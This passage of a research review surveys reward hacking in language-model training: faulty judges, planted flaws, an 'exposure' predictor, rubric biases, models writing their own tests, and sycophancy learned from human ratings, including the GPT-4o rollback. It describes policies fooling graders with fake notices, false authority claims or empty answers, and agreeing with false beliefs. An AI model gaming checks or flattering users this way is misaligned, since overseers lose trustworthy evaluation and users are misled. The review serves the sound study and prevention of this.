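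Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's answers are spread evenly from 95 to 105. A judge that accepts anything from 90 to 110 passes all of them, so the policy gains nothing by shifting its answers up or down. A judge that accepts only 100 to 110 passes half, but would pass all of them if the policy shifted its answers up by 5. Real arithmetic mistakes are less regular, but Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushes the policy towards consistent over- or underestimates.

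A developer who chose between these two judges by their initial error rates, or by J, would choose the more harmful one.

### Alternating with a correct checker

If a correct checker takes too many resources to use on every training step, a developer could use it on some of them. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. When training would otherwise collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, but one step in two prevented the collapse.

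In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty judge then accepted every answer, so its steps had no effect and all further learning came from the exact checker. "Certainly" is easy to combine with correct reasoning because it doesn't interfere with the sum. A fake program with a made-up result does interfere, so the faulty judge's steps can undo what the policy learns from the exact checker.

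Using the correct checker on even one step in ten can take a lot of work outside mathematics. If the medical assistant's correct checker were a doctor, the doctor would have to check 12,800 answers in a run of this size.

Moya and colleagues use correct labels to check a sample of the answers that the judge has accepted. They then adjust each update to make the errors they find less likely, without slowing the rise in accepted answers. In their test, the model had to replace digits according to a set of rules, and the judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers the judge would reject. After ordinary GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. With their method, 95.2% were right when they checked a quarter of accepted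 answers during training, and 97.2% were right when they checked all of them.

They also prove that no method using only the judge's scores can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, because two tasks with different right answers can produce identical training records if the judge accepts the same answers in both.

### Planted errors and a simple task

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves and studied only arithmetic, so their results may not carry over to real judges. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, and found broadly the same pattern. The results were less stable with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where near-miss errors caused collapse rather than a plateau unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

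The planted errors were also unusually consistent, because the judge accepted the rewarded word every time. When Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. A right answer always scored 1, while a wrong answer with the word averaged only 0.8 or 0.5, so being right still earned more on average. This is a better explanation than the low conditional advantage Gupta and Joshi cite, because conditional advantage depends on the correct scores, not on how often the judge makes the error.

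Studies of natural errors give mixed results. The leaky Python tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also make systematic errors, but training with them did not measurably hurt performance on held-out problems. The errors had little in common. The problem with the most confirmed errors had 55 wrong programs, all different. The trained models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model or a longer run might still find a pattern.

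Li and colleagues tested whether it matters if a judge accepts the same error on many prompts. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a judge that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose by 66 points when all 64 shared one. When each problem had a separate copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference. They suggest that whether problems share an error is one reason why leaky tests do little harm while other errors ruin a model, but they haven't tested this on a language model.

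Errors that nobody planted can cause collapse. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to check mathematics answers, then used it as a judge to train a policy. After about 450 steps, the judge's scores rose sharply while the gold reward, from GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to output a single bracket or a long string of nonsense, which the judge accepted. Like "python", these outputs were accepted on many problems and replaced real answers.

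*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about conditional advantage to open-ended tasks. The researchers planted biases in an AI judge that scored medical answers and instruction following. The more closely the rewarded habit was associated with good answers early in training, the sooner the policy exploited the bias.

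Egashira and colleagues conclude that the harm from a faulty judge is hard to predict before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, are more hopeful about predicting it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a computer system allows or blocks a request, a task for which a program can work out exactly which facts matter. Before training, they gave each faulty judge pairs of prepared explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. They also recorded whether it tended to score too high or too low, and used a short trial run to see how quickly its scores reached the maximum.

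These measurements predicted the kind of failure. One judge accepted any list of facts that was sufficient to explain the decision, even if most of them were irrelevant. It preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs and tended to give scores that were too high. The policy trained with it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The policy's gold reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while training with the exact score raised it to 0.871. Another judge checked only the decision and chose between explanations no better than chance. Nearly every answer soon got full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps had no effect. Judges that rarely preferred the worse explanation did no clear harm. The measurements were much less able to predict the size of the damage, which varied when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the tests with other models and settings.

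## Which rewarded flaws the model finds

Most judges make more than one exploitable error. A language model that grades short answers against a key may accept a lone punctuation mark, a phrase that introduces reasoning but has none after it, or a bare statement that the answer is correct. A policy trained with such a judge usually adopts one of these flaws or none. Testing the judge alone can't show which, if any, the policy will adopt, because a flaw that the judge always accepts does no harm if the policy never produces it.

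### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the outcome from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*.

*N* is the number of answers the policy writes in one training step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the flaw, and *a* is the share of those flawed answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of answers with the flaw that are rewarded per step at the start of training.

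Suppose the medical assistant writes 256 answers per step, and its judge sometimes accepts three kinds of answer that contain no dose at all:

| Flaw | Share of starting answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of medical authority | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Fake notice to the grader | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Opening phrase with nothing after it | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |

The claim of authority is the most common flaw, and the judge accepts the opening phrase most readily. But the fake notice earns the most rewards per step, so Lyu and colleagues' rule predicts that the policy will exploit it first.

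### Thirty-six runs with seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and seven AI judges with between 0.5 billion and 35 billion parameters. They studied 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer that earlier work had shown can fool such judges. To measure *a*, they submitted an example of each kind as the answer to 471 problems.

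On its own, the policy produced any of the 14 flaws in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each flaw made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This let them separate how often the policy produced a flaw from how readily the judges accepted it.

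They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Of the 36 runs, 21 used planted flaws and hard problems, 12 used planted flaws and easy problems, and three used hard problems without planted flaws. For each flaw, they measured the share of test answers that had the flaw, were wrong and passed the judge. The flaw counted as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

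In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited was the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, as in the medical example, it was neither.

These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they start from only three versions of the policy. Acceptance alone was also a fairly good guide to whether the policy would exploit a flaw. In the runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher acceptance rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 94% of the time. Adding exposure raised this to 97%. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of several flaws the policy will exploit when the judge accepts them all.

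Six further runs tested the two factors against each other. Each run had only two planted flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, with one flaw more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. The more common flaw had the higher exposure in four runs, and the more acceptable one did in the other two. In all six, the policy exploited the flaw with the higher exposure first.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, as expected if a flaw needs a certain number of rewards to spread. In the main runs, each exploited flaw had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. Lyu and colleagues' equation predicts exploitation at about step 89 for the fake notice in the medical example, with a 90% range from about 47 to 167. In the six runs with two planted flaws, exploitation began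 within the predicted range but always earlier than its centre.

Developers often respond to a known flaw by blocking it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a filter that rejected one flaw. In two runs, they blocked the flaw with the highest acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited, and it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in three of the four runs.

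### Why the policy exploited hard prompts

In the main runs, the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight. No pair showed exploitation only on the easy problems.

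The judges accepted the flawed answers equally often in both cases, but GRPO gave those answers different advantages. If the judge passes a share *q* of a group, the scores have a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and each accepted answer has an advantage of

(1 − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)) = √((1 − *q*) / *q*).

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled passed about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.73 on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes both figures about 6% smaller. They put the ratio between the two advantages at about 2.6.

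The judge also rejects some of the flawed answers, and each rejection pushes the policy away from the flaw. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the flaw's advantage is

(*a* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

A flaw gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other answers. For the three flaws in the medical example, the average advantages are:

| Flaw | Hard prompts (*q* = 20%) | Easy prompts (*q* = 65%) |
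|---|---|---|
| Claim of medical authority (*a* = 20%) | 0 | −0.94 |
| Fake notice to the grader (*a* = 60%) | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| Opening phrase (*a* = 95%) | 1.9 | 0.63 |

Training makes the fake notice more common on hard prompts and slightly less common on easy ones. The opening phrase still has a positive advantage on easy prompts, so training for more than 300 steps might have led to exploitation there too.

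This calculation also shows that a flaw with high exposure may not spread. In the example, the claim of authority has the second-highest exposure, but training does not favour it even on hard prompts, because the judge accepts it no more often than an average answer. The one wrong prediction in the runs with a filter has a similar explanation. The judge accepted the flaw with the highest exposure 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of answers overall, so the flaw had almost no advantage and did not spread. Multiplying the average advantage by *p* gives a score that corrects for this. This score distinguished exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was lower for flaws on easy problems.

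The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Gupta and Joshi describe independent evidence that difficulty plays a role. When a policy can alter its own tests, early attempts to cheat may fail and disappear before later ones succeed. This happens most readily when the policy rarely earns rewards honestly.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, reports that a model also exploited a flawed reward on easy tasks. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts that met explicit requirements, such as containing no commas, and secretly added a reward for the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the model's texts by step 38 when the model had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never did. This took 47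 steps when only the easiest requirement counted, which every text met, and 77 steps when the visible score was the average over seven requirements, which left the model room to improve.

The difference probably comes from how good answers were scored in each experiment. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer already earned the highest score, so a flawed answer could at best equal it. Prime Intellect added the reward for "silver" to the score for meeting the requirements, so a text with the word always scored higher than an equally good text without it. Easy prompts therefore offer some protection against errors that let a bad answer pass, but not against a bonus for a habit that good answers can also have.

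Prime Intellect also tried to discourage "silver" by adding a requirement that no word contain the letter "v". This made the model adopt "silver" faster. The requirement limited how much the model could gain from the visible task, so the hidden reward accounted for more of the remaining differences between texts.

### How one flaw displaces another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which flaw spreads first but not what happens next. As a flaw spreads, it changes the group of answers that GRPO compares each answer with.

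Suppose the fake notice has taken over nearly all the medical assistant's answers. The judge accepts 60% of them, so *q* is now about 60%. The notice has an average advantage of zero, because it is compared with copies of itself. The opening phrase, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, has an average advantage of 0.71. The phrase can now replace the notice if the policy still produces it occasionally. The claim of authority can't replace the notice, because its average advantage has fallen to −0.82.

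Lyu and colleagues saw a second flaw spread in six runs, counting the extra experiments. In each, the judge accepted the later flaw more often than the earlier one. In one run, false claims of authority had spread by step 50. By step 70, the policy had also begun to assert that its answer was correct and promise a proof. The judge accepted 61% of the claims of authority in the initial test and 90% of the promised proofs, but the starting policy had produced claims of authority more than five times as often.

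A flaw can also disappear before it becomes dominant. In a repeat of this run with a different random seed, the promised proofs disappeared from the policy's answers, and the claims of authority remained dominant until the end.

### Four biases in a rubric judge

The flaws that Lyu and colleagues studied replace the answer. Many real biases instead reward a habit that can appear in good or bad answers, such as a friendly closing phrase. Wang and colleagues studied such habits with CHERRL, an environment in which the researchers choose the judge's bias and can measure its effect separately.

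In CHERRL, one AI judge scores an answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for the rewarded habit and adds 0.5 if it is present. The rubric score serves as the gold reward, although the policy also trains on it as part of the total. Wang and colleagues tested four habits: using particular words, following a fixed layout, ending with warm wishes, and praising the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO separately for each habit on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset.

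The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add warm wishes on VerInstruct or to use the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these habits were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in the time available.

For the other six runs, they counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the habit had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They compared this step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer (one with a rubric score above 0.5) has the habit, divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. For example, if 5% of good answers and 9% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is 0.53.

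| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm wishes | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Habits that occurred more often in good answers tended to spread sooner. Wang and colleagues think this is because training on the rubric score reinforces these habits along with the good answers, even before the bonus has much effect.

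Six runs can't establish that the odds ratio is the cause, and a further test weakens the case for it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Their figures for these two habits don't fit the relationship well, although they conclude that it holds at every bonus size. At both new bonus sizes, the fixed layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench, yet it spread much later. With a bonus of 1.0, the layout had an odds ratio of 0.95 and exploitation began at step 262, compared with 0.87 and step 70 for the words. The size of the bonus also mattered, as exploitation of the words on HealthBench began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

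After exploitation began, the habit's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the fixed layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The layout was also the hardest habit to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each habit directly, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts for the layout, compared with 95% for self-praise, 99% for the warm wishes and 100% for the particular words. This difficulty is a plausible explanation for the layout's slow growth, although the evidence comes from a single difficult habit.

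The habits that spread first weren't the most harmful. To measure the damage from the bias, Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on each dataset without any bonus. On HealthBench, this policy improved from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned to use particular words improved only to 44.4, three points lower. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, while the one that learned to add warm wishes scored 43.2, even though the self-praise began almost 400 steps later than the warm wishes. Self-praise also did the most damage on VerInstruct, where the policy scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bias.

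### Exposure, odds ratios and conditional advantage

Exposure and the odds ratio both resemble conditional advantage, which Egashira and colleagues measured for rewarded words. The reweighting formula relates the three. Under weak optimization pressure, the change in a flaw's share depends on *p* and on the difference in mean score between answers with and without the flaw.

Exposure includes *p* and the mean score with the flaw, which is *a* when the flaw replaces the answer and the judge either passes or fails it. Exposure leaves out the mean score of the other answers, so it predicts poorly when *a* is close to *q*.

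For a habit that accompanies an answer, the difference in mean scores consists of the bonus and the difference in quality between answers with and without the habit. The odds ratio and conditional advantage both describe the difference in quality. Neither includes the bonus or the habit's frequency, although Egashira and colleagues consider initial frequency alongside conditional advantage.

The three measures give the same prediction for a habit that is common, reliably rewarded and more frequent in good answers. Their predictions can conflict for a flaw that replaces the answer, such as a lone punctuation mark. A lone punctuation mark is never a right answer, so its odds ratio is zero and its conditional advantage is negative. Both values suggest that the flaw will spread late or not at all. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did fade.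 But Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited flaws that were never right, even though it initially produced them in only about 1% to 3% of answers.

The difference may lie in how quickly the policies learned to answer correctly. Egashira and colleagues' policies soon became good at sums, so honest answers earned nearly as much reward as answers with the rewarded phrase. Lyu and colleagues' policy at first solved its problems only one time in six, and a flaw that the judge accepted 60% of the time kept earning more than honest answers. Neither study varied the speed of learning to test this.

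Exposure is hard to apply to habits like those in CHERRL. A friendly closing phrase has no single acceptance rate, because the score depends mostly on the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues also did not vary a habit's frequency independently of its association with good answers, so the habits that spread early may have been more common to begin with. An experiment like Lyu and colleagues', with each habit planted at several rates, could separate the effects of frequency and association.

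A developer can calculate exposure with just the judge, a list of flaws and a sample of the policy's answers. The odds ratio and conditional advantage also require a trusted score for each sampled answer, which developers often lack.

None of the measures accounts for how easily a flaw spreads from one prompt to another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts revealed some of the tests. Programs that passed only those tests were usually genuine but faulty attempts. A much smaller number returned the expected outputs for the visible examples. Both kinds earned full reward. The faulty attempts had higher exposure as a group because they were more common, but the copied outputs came to dominate training. Copying works on every problem, like the shared wrong answer in Li and colleagues' experiment, while the mistakes in genuine attempts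 differ from one problem to the next. A developer who calculates exposure for a broad category of errors could therefore overestimate the danger from errors that have little in common.

### The same flaw in different training runs

Exposure is a way to compare flaws within a run, but predicting when a policy will exploit a particular flaw also requires information about the run itself. Deng and colleagues carried out 325 runs with two Qwen3 models, mostly on programming problems where the model could pass by writing its own test function instead of solving the problem. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner.

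The training settings strongly affected how early cheating began. It began earlier when the policy generated more answers to each prompt, probably because the policy had more chances to produce a rare flaw. Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when the policy has few correct answers to compete with the cheating. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about difficulty.

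SimHack, the simulator the paper is named after, predicts these effects from a few completed runs. It tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, cheat or do something else, and learns how rewards on one problem change those probabilities on the others. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin to cheat under eight new training recipes, with a typical error of 11%. Estimates from five actual runs of each recipe had an error of 24%, because repeated runs varied so much. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new problem orders, which delayed cheating by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones. However, the simulator needs completed runs on the same problems, with the cheating already identified.

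### Flaws that nobody planted

In Lyu and colleagues' three runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, but rare flaws can still be learned. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of stories containing it rose from 0.16% in the starting model to 48% after 100 steps. With a batch of 128 stories, the initial exposure was about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so an exposure that is harmless in one training setup may be dangerous in another. The 0.16% is also uncertain, because a single appearance in 640 stories would give the same figure.

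Such low rates are hard to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate them for GPT-OSS-20b on programming problems with faulty checkers. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to cheating, counted how often it then cheated, and adjusted for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of about three in a billion, while directly sampling around 10,000 answers gave about three in 10,000. The method missed most of the early cheating because it did not follow from any reasoning about cheating.

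The rise in these estimates still showed which kinds of cheating the model would later learn. But EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating instead of using reinforcement learning, and the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on cheating from models that were not.

Policies do find flaws without such help. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs on mathematics problems with an AI judge whose errors nobody had planted. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, typically within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so nobody could have predicted which five would fail by measuring the judge and the starting policy.

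Whether training leads to cheating also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of examples contained cheating, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports difficulty getting Qwen3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finds that GPT-OSS models generalize cheating from one programming problem to another much more readily.

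The policies in all these reinforcement learning experiments were small. Lyu and colleagues trained at 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest policy that Deng and colleagues or Wang and colleagues trained had 4 billion. Larger models may produce a known flaw at a different rate, which a developer can measure before training. They may also produce new flaws that the developer hasn't thought to look for, and the developer can't use exposure to rank those.

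## Agreement, length and persuasiveness: biases learned from human ratings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the flaws or chose them in advance. Human ratings contain unintended flaws, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them, look thorough or sound certain. Such a bias can grow or shrink when the reward model is trained on the ratings, and again when the policy is trained with the reward model.

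The best-studied case is sycophancy, which here mainly means agreeing with a user's false belief. Researchers also use the word for other kinds of flattery and deference.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user objected. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those features. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But each feature changed the probability that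 raters preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, or at least not clearly right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they re-examined hh-rlhf and two other collections of ratings. An AI grader, which matched the majority of human labellers in 92% of 299 test cases, judged how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

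| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified. But the average can mislead, since Chatbot Arena raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement can cause problems. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right. The reward model would then make a mistake that the raters did not.

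The differences between the datasets may depend partly on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the misconception in it. Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own prompts, and the result for moral claims there fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so this is weak support.

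### From ratings to a gap in scores

Under the usual model of raters' choices, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Shapira and colleagues extend this to all the answers a policy might give to a prompt that contains a false belief. They pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, weighting each answer in proportion to its probability under the starting policy. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones.

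Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce an average score gap that favours correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The fawning answer outweighs the other nine because a near-certain loss implies a very large difference in scores.

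Real choices may not fit any set of scores, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The gap can then have the opposite sign from the raters' average log-odds. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's estimates of them are off by two percentage points on average, any bias above 0.22 is large enough, and the 60% preference exceeds that threshold.

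Optimization can then make the policy much more biased than the raters. Suppose half of the starting answers agree with the false belief and each scores 0.41 more than a correction. By the reweighting formula, the share of agreeing answers at the ideal optimum is:

| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

At β = 1, the policy agrees exactly as often as raters chose agreement. At higher β, it agrees almost every time, even if raters only mildly preferred agreement.

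### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three reward models.

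The gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. When a different model wrote the answers and the reward model picked the best of N, agreement rose with N on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the same reward model defined the gap and picked the winners. Some of the gap may also come from style, since answers written to support the user probably sound more encouraging and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

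Their evidence from actual training is more limited. They compared one public model before and after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and found more sycophancy afterwards. Because they studied only one finished model, they couldn't separate the effect of the reward gap from the effects of everything else in its training.

Newer reward models also favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them near the top of a public ranking. It used only questions that each reward model judged correctly when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. One model, from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured right suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time. It had judged the same questions correctly without a suggestion,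 so the user's opinion often changed its judgment.

Other preferences are weaker in the reward model than in the raters. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf. The model's ranking differed from the raters' on 43% of the answer pairs before training and on 26% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the same pairs independently, agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the model matched them both times, but on only 34% of those where it differed both times. Many of the choices the model failed to learn were therefore probably ambiguous or mistaken. Training on the human ratings also weakened a bias towards style that the model had learned from earlier data, cutting the extra reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09.

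### From reward model to policy

When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also compared best-of-N selection using the ordinary reward model with selection using the same model shown a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. The ordinary version selected less truthful answers.

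Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, made a similar comparison using PPO. In 80% of their preference pairs, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the rejected answer did. They trained one ordinary reward model and two with a penalty for scoring answers differently depending on whether they contained the phrase. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. With the two penalized reward models, the figures were 63% and 20%.

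All three policies started from a model that had been trained to imitate the preferred answers and already tended to use the phrase. Training with the ordinary reward model therefore maintained this tendency, while training with the best corrected one largely removed it. But the users in these prompts had suggested the right answer, so the experiment measures the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false beliefs.

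Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how undeserved agreement itself grows during training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using AI judges whose rubrics either emphasized or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony. Some of the rubrics equated the value with agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting a user who was factually wrong. The table shows how much more often policies trained on the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately:

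| Training step | 10 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in inappropriate agreement | 0.3 points | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The difference was still growing when training stopped, but it was small (39.9% against 36.9%), even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. These rewards didn't use human ratings, so the result applies only to the last step, from judge to policy.

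### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. It subtracts an amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer:

λ = max( 0, (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀) ),

where *m*₁/*m*₀ is again the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a behaviour, here agreement. The penalty divides those odds by exp(βλ), which is the same number, so the share of agreeing answers stays at its starting level. In the example of the 60% preference, λ is 0.41 at any β. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero.

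The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers compare with each other, or how correcting answers do, so training can still make both kinds clearer or more polite. This is why, among policies that don't agree more than the starting policy did, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary optimum, measured by KL divergence.

But the penalty removes only part of the harm. A policy that starts by endorsing half of its users' false beliefs will still endorse half of them, whereas a correct judge would push that share towards zero.

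It also requires a program that detects agreement and identifies false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They did not test either version in training, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

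Penalizing all agreement would be simpler but harmful. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from reward models by deleting the direction in the models' activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They could not reduce agreement with incorrect suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version.

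OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the model did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

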